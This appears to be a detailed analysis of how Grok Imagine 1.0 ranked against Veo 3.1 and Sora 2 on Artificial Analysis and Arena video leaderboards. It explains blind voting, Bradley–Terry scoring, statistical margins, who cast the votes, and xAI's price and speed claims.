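# Grok Imagine 1.0's leaderboard rankings against Veo 3.1 and Sora 2

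## The video models and how blind votes rank them

Grok Imagine 1.0 is a video generator that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released in early 2026. It makes short clips with sound, either from a written prompt alone (text-to-video) or by animating a supplied picture, usually with a prompt to guide the movement (image-to-video). Its rivals at the time included Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and Arena, a voting site called LMArena until early 2026, publish well-known rankings of such models. Both show people pairs of clips without naming the models, ask them to vote for the one they prefer, and turn the votes into scores.

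The leaderboards rely on human viewers because automatic measures of video quality agree only weakly with what people prefer. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) described an early voting site for generated images and video, and tested whether AI models could stand in for the voters. The best of them, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.22 with human judgements of quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those models are long out of date, but the 2026 rankings still rely on human votes.

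### Grok Imagine 1.0

xAI brought the model out in two steps. On 28 January 2026 it opened a programming interface, through which other companies' software can order clips and pay for them by the second. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) presents it as a tool for making video from text, animating a picture and editing existing footage. On 2 February the company announced version 1.0 to the general public in a post on X. TechSpot (2026) quotes the post, which promised ten-second videos, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio". xAI also promised smoother motion and a closer match to the prompt, as eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) reported. The controversies in that headline concerned sexual images of real people that users had made with Grok's image tools without consent, and French, British and EU authorities were investigating.

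The January announcement gives no version number. DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* treats the interface and the consumer release as one model, and the rankings list it under the interface's name, grok-imagine-video. Clips can last up to 10 seconds in xAI's apps and 15 seconds through the interface. The resolution is either 854×480 pixels (480p) or 1280×720 (720p), the highest that xAI's *Video Overview* lists for this model. Grok Imagine generates sound along with the picture, including speech, effects and music.

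xAI published nothing about how it built the model. Its documentation of a later version does contain one technical detail: according to xAI's *Video Generation*, grok-imagine-video-1.5 answers a text prompt by first making a still picture and then animating it. xAI attributes that method to version 1.5 and its cheaper variant. For version 1.0, outsiders have had to judge by the clips.

### Veo 3.1 and Sora 2

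Google released Veo 3.1 and a faster version, Veo 3.1 Fast, on 15 October 2025 as a paid preview for developers. Fortin, Cobo and Vernade (2025) promised richer sound and better results for clips that start from a picture in *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*. Users could also supply up to three reference pictures to keep a character consistent, or extend a clip by generating new footage from its last second. Google updated the model on 13 January 2026, two weeks before xAI's launch. The update improved the handling of reference pictures and added vertical video for phones (Fortin, 2026, *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*).

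OpenAI launched Sora 2, which also generates synchronized speech and sound effects, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) focuses mostly on physics. It gives the example of a missed basketball shot that bounces off the backboard, where older models might have moved the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt. OpenAI introduced Sora 2 Pro, an experimental, higher-quality version, the same day. OpenAI's developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, recommends Sora 2 for quick drafts and the slower, more expensive Sora 2 Pro for finished work. OpenAI shut both models down on 24 September 2026, so nobody can make new Sora clips to check old comparisons.

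| Model | First release | Clip length | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 28 January 2026 | 1 to 15 seconds | 480p, 720p |
| Veo 3.1 | 15 October 2025 | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 720p, 1080p, 4K |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 15 October 2025 | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 720p, 1080p |
| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | 4, 8 or 12 seconds, later up to 20 | 720p |
| Sora 2 Pro | 30 September 2025 | 4, 8 or 12 seconds, later up to 20 | 720p, 1792×1024, later 1080p |

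The Veo figures come from Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*. Sora's early limits match those in Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API*, and TestingCatalog (2026) reported Grok Imagine's one-second minimum.

The models also differ in price. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives $4.20 for a minute of Grok Imagine video with sound, $12 for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro. The Sora 2 Pro figure is the rate for 1792×1024 pixels, which the price list in OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* gives as 50 cents a second. At 720p, the highest resolution Grok Imagine 1.0 could produce, Sora 2 Pro cost $18 a minute and plain Sora 2 cost $6. At equal resolution, Sora 2 Pro therefore cost about four times as much as Grok Imagine, not seven times as much, as the article mentions.

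### Why one model has several entries

Viewers vote on clips, and one model can produce quite different clips depending on its settings, so a ranking may list each setting separately. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which reproduces Arena's image-to-video list from February 2026, has four entries for Google's Veo 3.1: Veo 3.1 Audio, Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p, Veo 3.1 Fast Audio and Veo 3.1 Fast Audio 1080p. Grok Imagine has two entries, one at 480p and one at 720p.

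Speed accounts for some of these splits. Veo 3.1 Fast and Veo 3.1 are separate products, as are Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro, and the faster version produces different footage. Resolution matters because viewers can see the finer detail of a 1080p clip on a large enough screen. Sound alone can decide a vote when the prompt calls for dialogue, and some generators produce no sound, so Artificial Analysis ranks silent clips and clips with sound separately.

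A claim such as "model X beat Veo 3.1" is incomplete without the name of the entry. A model's rank also depends partly on how many variants of its rivals the site lists, and Artificial Analysis is open about deciding that itself.

### A blind vote, step by step

The procedure began with chatbots. *Chatbot Arena*, the site that later became Arena, opened in May 2023 and asked visitors to choose between two anonymous answers to their own question. Video sites work in much the same way:

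1. A prompt comes in. The voter may write it, or the site may take it from a stock. For image-to-video, both models also receive the same starting picture.
2. The site picks two models and obtains a clip from each. Because a clip can take minutes to make, some sites prepare clips in advance and show those.
3. The voter watches both clips, with no model names on the screen.
4. The voter picks the better clip. The site that Jiang and colleagues built also accepts "tie" and "both are bad".
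5. The site records the result, and at Arena the voter then sees which models made the clips.

Arena's *FAQ* says that the ranking counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. It also excludes votes from the mode in which users choose the two models themselves. The names are hidden to keep reputation, including voters' strong feelings about Google or Elon Musk, from affecting the result.

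The sites differ in who votes and on what. Arena takes votes from the public, while Artificial Analysis, under its current rules, counts only votes from private evaluators it has screened. Both sites record only a winner and a loser for each pair. A vote doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether the voter cared about the motion, the faces or the soundtrack.

### From votes to scores

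A plain percentage of wins would make a poor ranking, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Both sites use the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model that *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the original site's method, traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every competitor one number for strength. The difference between two numbers then fixes the chance that one competitor beats the other. If A and B stand for the scores of two models:

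P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

If two models have equal scores, the exponent is zero and each has a one-half chance of winning a vote. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91% of votes. The scale comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, so people call these numbers Elo scores even when they are calculated with the Bradley–Terry model.

Leads at the top of a ranking are usually far smaller than 400 points. For a 100-point lead, 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 64% of votes. For a 10-point lead, 10^(−10/400) is 0.944, and 1/1.944 gives 51.4%, so viewers comparing two models 10 points apart still prefer the lower-ranked one almost 49 times in 100.

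The scores come from a procedure called maximum likelihood, which uses all the votes at once to find the scores under which those votes would have been most probable. The simplest case has two models. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the best-fitting lead is 100 points, because under the formula a 100-point lead gives A a 64% chance of winning each vote.

Suppose that B also wins 640 of 1,000 votes against a third model, C. The formula then implies that A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them. If A wins only 700 of 1,000, no three scores can reproduce all three results exactly. The best compromise puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C. These scores predict 62% for A against B and for B against C, where the actual share was 64%, and 72% for A against C, where it was 70%.

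The rating method uses votes between A and B, and between B and C, to help place A against C, so a site with dozens of models does not need many votes for every possible pair. Its main assumption is that one number can describe a video generator. But as Artificial Analysis points out in its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, one generator may lead on human performance and lip movement and another on animation. The overall score averages over whatever mix of prompts the voters saw, and a different mix could produce a different order.

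### Why the sites stopped updating game by game

The original Elo system works differently. It adjusts two players' ratings after each game, by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability from the formula above, and K scales the rating change. With K at 32, a player rated 1200 gains about 11.5 points for beating a player rated 1100 and drops about 20.5 for losing to them.

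Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models, A and B, both start on 1000 and each wins one vote against the other. A ends on about 998.5 if it wins first and then loses, but on about 1001.5 if it loses first and then wins. The Bradley–Terry model rates the two equally in either case, which better reflects one win each.

Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a finished AI model normally doesn't change. Chatbot Arena first used Elo updates, then switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. Arena explained at the time that it had the complete record of votes and that most models do not change, so it had no reason to let the order of votes affect the scores. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains mathematically that a score updated with every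 new vote never converges, while a score calculated from all the votes together converges to the true value, provided that a fixed true value exists.

That proviso does not always hold, because companies can change a model without changing its name. When Arena separated two dated versions of OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one, the older scored 1201 and the newer 1152. Video models have dated versions too. OpenAI's developer reference lists October and December 2025 versions of Sora 2, and Google updated Veo 3.1 in January, only weeks before the votes that compared it with Grok Imagine.

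New models are also harder to rank. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested four ranking methods on two collections of votes about AI models and checked the rankings against votes they had held back. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, the Elo results depended heavily on settings such as K. The Bradley–Terry model has no such settings, but it was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and it could make a new model look stronger than it was. LMArena has since added a reweighting step to its published ranking code for models with fewer votes. Even so, a model that ranks first in its opening days may still look stronger than it is.

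### Why scores from two sites do not compare

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score in a ranking changes nothing, and each site can choose where to set its scale. Artificial Analysis now sets its text-to-video scale by giving Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) exactly 1000 points. A score of 1300 on one site and 1050 on another could describe the same quality of video. The same is true of scores from two Artificial Analysis video rankings, because the site calculates a separate set of scores for each.

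Even the gaps between models' scores are not directly comparable across sites. A 20-point lead means 52.9% of votes on any site, but those votes depend on the site's voters, its prompts, and the clip length and resolution it chose. Two sites can therefore disagree about the order of two models without either being wrong.

### How many votes a small lead needs

Chance alone will put one of two equally good models ahead. If viewers have no preference between models A and B, A's share of n votes will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and 95 times in 100 it will fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.98/√n, of one half. A 10-point lead corresponds to a share 0.0144 above one half. Setting 0.98/√n equal to 0.0144 gives n ≈ 4,600, the approximate number of votes needed to rule out chance at the 95% level.

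| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 464,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures are also somewhat low. With 4,600 votes, a model that is truly 10 points better has only an even chance of showing a lead large enough to rule out a tie. An 80% chance requires about 9,500 votes.

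The vote count listed beside a model in a ranking covers votes against all opponents, and few of those may have been against its closest rival. The other votes still help estimate the gap between the two, because the Bradley–Terry model also uses indirect comparisons. If two models each spread their votes evenly over about 30 opponents of similar strength, each needs roughly 9,000 votes in total to estimate that gap as precisely as 4,600 direct comparisons would.

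### Margins of error and rank spread

Rankings show this uncertainty as a 95% interval. A score of 1300±10 means a range of 1290 to 1310. If the site collected a new set of votes many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce. Arena first estimated these ranges by repeatedly drawing votes at random from its real collection and measuring how much the scores moved. It now uses a direct formula, which is faster.

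The interval accounts only for random variation in the votes, not for differences between the people who vote and the people who will use the model. It can be somewhat too narrow even as a measure of that variation. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its calculation treats every vote as independent, although one evaluator casts many votes and many votes concern the same prompt.

Arena also turns the intervals into a range of possible places, the rank spread. To find a model's best possible place, it counts the rivals whose whole interval lies above the model's own and adds one. For the worst possible place, it counts the rivals whose upper limit is higher than the model's lower limit and again adds one. Here is how that works out for four invented models:

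| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1300±10 | 1290 to 1310 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1292±8 | 1284 to 1300 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1275±10 | 1265 to 1285 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1250±6 | 1244 to 1256 | 4 | 4 to 4 |

Arena sorts models by score and gives each its own place, so Model A, with the highest score, is first. But Model B's rank spread also begins at 1, and the votes do not show which of the two is better.

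Arena uses a cautious rule that treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the table, even A and C are tied because both could rank second, although A's entire score interval lies above C's. Two scores can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of 10 points and the errors are independent, the margin on the gap between them is about 14 points rather than 20, because both errors are seldom large in opposite directions at once. A 16-point lead would then be statistically significant despite the overlap, while a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

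## First place at Artificial Analysis in January 2026

When xAI opened its API on 28 January 2026, it published a table of five models' text-to-video rankings from Artificial Analysis. Grok Imagine ranked first. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast was fourth and Veo 3 fifth, while OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro was ninth and Sora 2 twelfth.

xAI took these places from Artificial Analysis' website at midnight Pacific time, as the day of the announcement began. Artificial Analysis had therefore almost certainly received clips from the model, and collected votes on them, before the interface opened to the public.

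The table skips seven of the first twelve places, including second and third. Those two probably went to Gen-4.5, from the New York startup Runway, and Kling 2.5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Kling AI. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists the models that Grok Imagine beat at launch as Runway Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1, in that order. If "Veo 3.1" there means Veo 3.1 Fast, which xAI put fourth, then Runway and Kling took second and third. Both had also led the ranking in late 2025. Neither xAI nor the article states their places.

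xAI's table has no row for the full Veo 3.1 either. It was somewhere below Grok Imagine, but its exact place is unknown.

In November 2026, xAI still showed the same table on its product page, dated January, although Grok Imagine 1.0 had dropped to sixth by early April.

### How close the text-to-video ranking was

The table gives ranks without scores or margins of error, so it doesn't show how far ahead Grok Imagine was. Scores from before and after the launch give some idea. The Decoder reported the leading scores of 30 November 2025, eight weeks before xAI's announcement. *Text to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI video tool company Magic Hour, reproduces Artificial Analysis' scores from 6 April, almost ten weeks after the announcement.

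| Model | Score, 30 November 2025 | Place, 28 January 2026 | Score, 6 April 2026 | Place, 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | not yet released | 1 | 1229 | 6 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1247 | probably 2 | 1227 | 8 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 1225 | probably 3 | 1213 | 15 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | unknown | 4 | 1214 | 14 |
| Veo 3 | 1226 | 5 | 1221 | 10 |
| Veo 3.1 | unknown | unknown | 1215 | 13 |
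| Sora 2 Pro | 1206 | 9 | 1196 | 19 |
| Sora 2 | unknown | 12 | 1176 | 24 |

In April Grok Imagine led Runway Gen-4.5 by only two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that means viewers would prefer its clip 50.3% of the time. Telling such a small lead from a tie would take about 116,000 direct comparisons between the two models. Grok Imagine led Veo 3.1 by 14 points (an expected 52.0% of votes), OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro by 33 points (54.7%), and Sora 2 by 53 points (57.6%).

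These gaps are from April, and January's may have been different. Runway's lead over Veo 3, for example, shrank from 21 points in November to 6 in April. But the top models' scores were close in both months. In November, first-place Runway led Sora 2 Pro by 41 points, which means viewers would have preferred Sora 2 Pro's clip over Runway's about 44 times in 100.

The margins of error for January are also unknown. As a rough guide, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* showed margins of about 9 points in June 2026 for models with around 6,000 votes each. With margins of that size, the uncertainty on the gap between two models is about 13 points. A two-point lead over Runway would then be a statistical tie, a 14-point lead over Veo 3.1 would be borderline, and a 33-point lead over Sora 2 Pro would be clear.

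A new model would normally have had fewer votes than that in its first week, and so a wider margin. Artificial Analysis' margins were also somewhat too narrow at the time. It has since changed its calculation so that each model's margin includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

### A larger lead in image-to-video, without Sora 2

xAI's announcement has no image-to-video table, but two news outlets reported that Grok Imagine led that ranking as well. The Rundown AI's *xAI's Grok Imagine climbs the leaderboards* (2026) did so on 30 January, and DeepLearning.AI's article agrees.

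Basenor's *Grok Imagine Takes Gold*, a post on an online shop's blog, gives a score of 1329 and calls it the highest image-to-video score at Artificial Analysis. The blog is a weak source, but this is the only score from around that time. The number is plausible, because Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026) lists Grok Imagine at 1333 on 6 April, when it was third behind two models released in March.

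Grok Imagine had a much clearer lead here than in text-to-video over the models that were already available when it launched. The closest of these in April was Kling 2.5 Turbo with 1295, 38 points lower. With that gap, viewers would choose Grok Imagine's clip over Kling's about 55% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance once each model has a few thousand votes.

Grok Imagine's lead over Google depends on which version of Veo 3.1 it is compared with. In April, Veo 3.1 Fast, the cheaper and faster version, had 1291 points and the full Veo 3.1 had 1247. Grok Imagine's expected share of votes was 56% against Veo 3.1 Fast and 62% against the full version. In text-to-video, by contrast, Google's two entries were one point apart.

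Sora 2 was probably not in this image-to-video ranking. Magic Hour's table combines scores from three voting sites, and it lists image-to-video scores for Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro from Design Arena but none from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' later *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* contains no Sora model either, although OpenAI had not yet shut Sora down in August 2026. Artificial Analysis kept both Sora models in its text-to-video ranking from January to April, which makes it less likely that it listed Sora 2 for image-to-video in January and removed it by April. The image-to-video result therefore compares Grok Imagine with Veo 3.1, but probably not with Sora 2.

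### Clips without sound

Both first places were in rankings of videos without audio. xAI introduced Grok Imagine as its most powerful "video-audio generative model", but the table below that description does not indicate that voters watched the videos without sound.

The main evidence comes from the previous leader, Runway Gen-4.5, which could not generate sound when it took first place in text-to-video. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* (2025) reports that it led a ranking for silent video, where it beat the non-audio versions of Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro. Two months later, xAI's table showed Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro in the same ranking.

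The later lists and scores fit this reading. Magic Hour's April copies include Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo, the models that Grok Imagine overtook, but neither appears in the rankings with sound that Artificial Analysis published in June and August. In June, Grok Imagine scored 1233 in silent text-to-video, close to the 1229 that Magic Hour had copied in April, but 1078 in the separate ranking with sound.

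Voters in January therefore judged only the picture. If a prompt called for a conversation, they could judge the faces and lip movements but not the voices. Neither the better audio xAI had promised nor the synchronized sound in Google's and OpenAI's models affected the result.

### How Artificial Analysis compares clips

Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts itself, while visitors to Arena can write their own. It also supplied the prompts for its earlier ranking of image generators. *Image Generators in the Arena*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how the company picked two models at random for that ranking, gave both the same prompt and let the public choose between the results.

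The video version worked similarly when Grok Imagine came out. On 17 January 2026, the Artificial Analysis voting page had keyboard shortcuts for preferring the left or right video and for pausing or restarting the clips, but no shortcut for a tie.

The company's choice of prompts can therefore affect the order of the models, and the list behind the January result is not public.

Artificial Analysis also fixes the settings. In June 2026 it measured price and generation time for five-second clips at 1080p and 24 frames a second, or the closest settings a model allowed, according to its *Sora 2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*. The clips that people voted on in January may have had other settings. In October, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* announced 1080p video as a coming improvement to the silent image-to-video ranking, which implies that voters had been seeing lower-resolution video.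 That would have favored Grok Imagine 1.0, which could not produce more than 720p, over Veo 3.1, which could.

By December 2026 the procedure was much more elaborate. The text-to-video ranking with sound used 1,000 prompts and the silent one used 500, and a person reviewed each prompt before use. Artificial Analysis sorted the prompts by use case, such as advertising, live-action film or social media, and by the ability they tested, such as physics, human anatomy or camera control. Ten categories of each kind make 100 combinations, with about ten prompts per combination if the 1,000 are spread evenly.

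A comparison in the current text-to-video rankings runs as follows:

1. The system chooses a combination of use case and ability, giving each an equal chance, and then draws a prompt at random from within it.
2. It selects clips that two models made from this prompt. The standard clip lasts 10 seconds, in widescreen format and at 1080p. If a model cannot manage that, the system shows its highest resolution or its longest clip, and never enlarges the picture.
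3. It assigns the clips to left and right at random, so that a habit of favouring one side cannot help any model.
4. The evaluator watches both clips at full size in a single player, switching between them. Short hints point out what the prompt is meant to test.
5. The evaluator can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds.

About one comparison in five is a quality check, a pair for which earlier viewers strongly agreed on the better clip. These comparisons do not count toward the scores. If an evaluator fails the checks, Artificial Analysis throws out all of their votes from that session. This catches people who click at random, since they will get about half of the checks wrong. Artificial Analysis describes these checks for text-to-video, but for image-to-video it mentions only that it screens evaluators beforehand.

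Artificial Analysis samples the categories evenly, so walkthroughs of buildings count as much as live-action film, regardless of how often people make each with these models. It also writes difficult prompts on purpose and retires those that no longer separate the models. The current ranking therefore reflects performance on hard prompts, and two models that differ clearly in it may perform similarly on simple requests.

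These safeguards cannot be assumed to have protected the January result. They belong to version 2 of the text-to-video test, and the silent image-to-video ranking was still at version 1.0 in October 2026. The current text-to-video scores also can't be used to confirm or correct the old ones, because Artificial Analysis now counts only votes on the new prompts.

Artificial Analysis says it accepts no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result. DeepLearning.AI, whose article is one of the main sources for the January rankings, disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis.

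### Who cast the votes

Artificial Analysis counted the public's votes in its ranking until the end of 2025. When Kling 2.5 Turbo took first place that October, a press release on Barchart (2025) described the ranking as the result of public voting.

The position in January 2026 is harder to establish, because Artificial Analysis later described its voters in different ways:

- In June and August 2026 it attributed its video rankings to "blind user votes" in its arena.
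- In October it attributed the image-to-video rankings to private evaluators. It added that the silent scores also included public votes cast before 1 January 2026, while the scores with sound included none.
- In December it stated that public votes did not count towards any of its video rankings.

Grok Imagine 1.0 came out four weeks after the cut-off of 1 January. Unless Artificial Analysis had the model before the new year, all votes on it were cast after the cut-off, so by October its silent image-to-video score was based entirely on private evaluators' votes. The same is probably true of its text-to-video score, although the October statement covers only image-to-video.

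This leaves unclear whose votes counted in January. Artificial Analysis may have stopped counting public votes on 1 January and left an outdated description on its website until the autumn, or it may have counted them for months and removed them afterwards. The first explanation is somewhat more likely, because the start of a year is a natural time to switch to a new group of voters but an odd cutoff for removing old votes later. The voting page was open on 17 January, but this does not show whether public votes counted, because the arena can accept them without using them, as it did in December.

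The older models Veo 3, Sora 2 Pro, Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo were already in the text-to-video ranking in 2025, when the public was voting, so their January scores must have been based at least partly on public votes. If private evaluators cast all the votes on Grok Imagine, the ranking combined the preferences of two groups.

This could affect the order of models that are only a few points apart. If the public liked Runway's clips more than the private evaluators did, the old public votes would lift Runway above the other 2025 models, but every vote between Runway and Grok Imagine would come from the evaluators. The Bradley–Terry model would fit one set of scores to both groups' votes, and those scores might not match either group's preferences exactly. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can tell whether such an effect helped or hurt Grok Imagine.

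### The price claim

xAI advertised the model as state of the art in cost and speed as well as quality. It explained that its early partners had found good clips of little use if each attempt was slow and expensive, since people usually try several versions of a prompt before they get what they want.

xAI had a strong case on price against Google and OpenAI. The Rundown AI and DeepLearning.AI both gave launch prices of $4.20 a minute for Grok Imagine, $12 for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro. These prices are not directly comparable, because Grok Imagine's includes sound, while the $12 for Veo 3.1 matches Google's rate for silent video. Cloudflare, which offers Veo 3.1 to its customers, lists 20 cents a second without sound and 40 cents with it, at either 720p or 1080p. A minute of Veo 3.1 with sound therefore costs $24, the figure that Artificial Analysis also gave in June.

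For Sora 2 Pro, the fairer figure is the 720p rate of $18 a minute, which RCTV (2026) also reported. The following prices are all for video with sound:

| Model | Price per minute | Price of an 8-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | $4.20 | $0.56 |
| Sora 2 | $6.00 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $9.00 | $1.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro, 720p | $18.00 | $2.40 |
| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $3.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro, 1792×1024 | $30.00 | $4.00 |

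With sound, Veo 3.1 cost almost six times as much as Grok Imagine, rather than three times. Sora 2 cost about 40% more than Grok Imagine, and Veo 3.1 Fast about twice as much.

Grok Imagine was not the cheapest video generator, though. Kling 2.5 Turbo, its close rival in the ranking, also cost $4.20 a minute, without sound. Lightricks' LTX-2 Fast, available since October 2025, made video with sound for $2.40 a minute in June, but viewers rated it much lower. xAI could fairly claim the best quality at its price.

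### The speed claim

xAI ran its own speed test. It sent ten prompts to each model ten times, asked for eight seconds of video at 720p, and reported the median time from the request to the finished clip. With 100 clips per model, a single slow response could not distort the result much. Eight seconds at 720p was also a setting that Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 could all produce, so none of them had to make a longer or larger clip than the others.

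The weakness is that the models ran on different services. xAI timed Grok Imagine on its own service, Veo on Google's, Sora on OpenAI's, and everything else on fal.ai, which hosts other companies' models. The time a customer waits includes any queue at the host, so a slow result from fal.ai could reflect a busy host rather than a slow model. This matters more for Kling and the other models xAI tested through fal.ai than for the five models in xAI's table, each of which ran on its maker's own service.

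Artificial Analysis' measurements were less flattering. DeepLearning.AI reported an average of 110.1 seconds for Grok Imagine, which was slower than Kling 2.5 Turbo and Vidu Q2, from the Chinese company Vidu. It was faster than Sora 2 Pro and Hailuo 2.3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Magic Hour's list from April gives quite different times for some of the same models:

| Model | Seconds, Artificial Analysis | Seconds, Magic Hour in April |
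|---|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39.1 | not listed |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89.2 | 89 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 110.1 | 23.1 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 167.1 | 186 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 448.4 | 136 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | not reported | 43.8 |
| Veo 3.1 | not reported | 48.9 |

The two sources agree on Kling and roughly on Hailuo, but Artificial Analysis' figure for Grok Imagine is almost five times Magic Hour's. Magic Hour calls its times approximate and does not explain how it obtained them, so Artificial Analysis' figure is the more trustworthy measurement. But it may not reflect the model's usual speed. In June, Artificial Analysis timed one clip a day and reported the median of 14 days. If it did the same in the winter, a new model's figure would have rested on a handful of clips, made while many customers were first trying the model. Congestion at launch could explain a high figure that later fell, though neither company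 gives that explanation.

Clip settings complicate the comparison with Sora 2 Pro. Artificial Analysis requested 1080p or the closest available setting, so it may have timed Sora 2 Pro at a higher resolution than Grok Imagine could produce. Higher-resolution video generally takes longer to generate, which could account for part of the 448 seconds.

Even so, Grok Imagine was faster than Sora 2 Pro in both sets of times, and faster than both versions of Veo 3.1 in Magic Hour's. xAI's claim to be faster than Google and OpenAI is therefore plausible. Its broader claim to lead on speed conflicts with Artificial Analysis' figures, in which Vidu Q2 took about a third as long as Grok Imagine. Kling 2.5 Turbo was also faster, cost the same, and probably ranked only two places lower in text-to-video, but xAI's table compared Grok Imagine only with Google's and OpenAI's models.

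## First place in Arena's image-to-video ranking in February 2026

In February 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 also took first place in Arena's image-to-video ranking, one point ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. The two were statistically tied, and still were in March, when Grok Imagine had almost five times as many votes. Arena's voters supplied their own pictures and prompts and could hear the clips, whereas voters in Artificial Analysis's January result judged silent video.

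### How people vote on video at Arena

Arena opened its video rankings in August 2025 on Discord, a group chat service, and added voting on its own website in January 2026. The website runs the usual blind vote between two clips. According to a guide that Arena (2026) updated in March, users must log in to take part. For image-to-video, they upload one picture with their prompt but can't choose which frame of the clip it becomes. The clips typically last 5 to 8 seconds and can take up to ten minutes to make. Users must watch both clips before they can vote.

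Each user could request only two pairs of clips a day. The image-to-video ranking gained about 5,200 votes a day between 10 February and 6 March, which would have required at least 2,600 voters a day under that limit.

Voters know what they wanted from their own pictures, so their votes reflect ordinary use better than votes on stock prompts would. But Arena does not control the mix of pictures and prompts.

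### From Discord votes to website votes

On Discord, other members could also see a user's clips and vote on them. The site revealed the models' names after two votes on a pair (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), and later votes did not count. The two votes were not fully independent because both voters had seen the same clips, so a model that happened to produce an unusually good clip could gain two votes from it.

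LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2026) had 246,130 votes on 9 January and gained only about 840 a day from Discord over the next three days. On 21 January, Arena began counting Discord and website votes together, and the ranking gained about 6,300 votes a day over the next 20 days. The website started with 15 video models, according to Arena's announcement, while the image-to-video ranking listed 27, so many older models were still ranked on old votes.

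On 10 March, Arena announced that only the person who wrote the prompt could now vote. It said this resulted from the move to the website, so the rule predates the announcement, but Arena gives no starting date. Arena also dropped its separate ranking based only on prompt authors' votes because it was now redundant.

The change of audience affects some comparisons with Grok Imagine more than others. The standard version of Veo 3.1 had about 16,600 votes by 12 January, all from Discord, and these still made up 71% of its total on 10 February. Grok Imagine joined a week after the merger, so website users probably cast most of its votes. Its closest rival, the 1080p version of Veo 3.1, also joined late, so much the same voters probably judged both.

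Arena also discards some votes. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns are so statistically unusual that they seem to be choosing arbitrarily. On 13 January 2026 it extended its removal of duplicates to video. This system keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common 0.5% of prompts. It removed about a tenth of all votes in the rankings that already used it. It seems to have removed very few in image-to-video, since old models from Runway, Pika and Luma that were no longer receiving new votes lost less than 1% of theirs between 9 and 21 January.

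Even so, scores moved by much more than one point that month. On 12 January the leading Google entry, identifiable from its vote count as the standard Veo 3.1, was 53 points ahead of Alibaba's Wan 2.5 in LMArena's ranking. Nine days later, after the new filter and the first website votes, its lead was 67 points. Some of that 14-point shift may be chance, but it shows roughly how much a change in the votes can widen the gap between two models.

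### How Grok Imagine reached first place

Arena added a 480p version of Grok Imagine to both of its video rankings on 28 January, the day xAI opened its API. On 4 February it added a 720p version to the image-to-video ranking, where it took first place.

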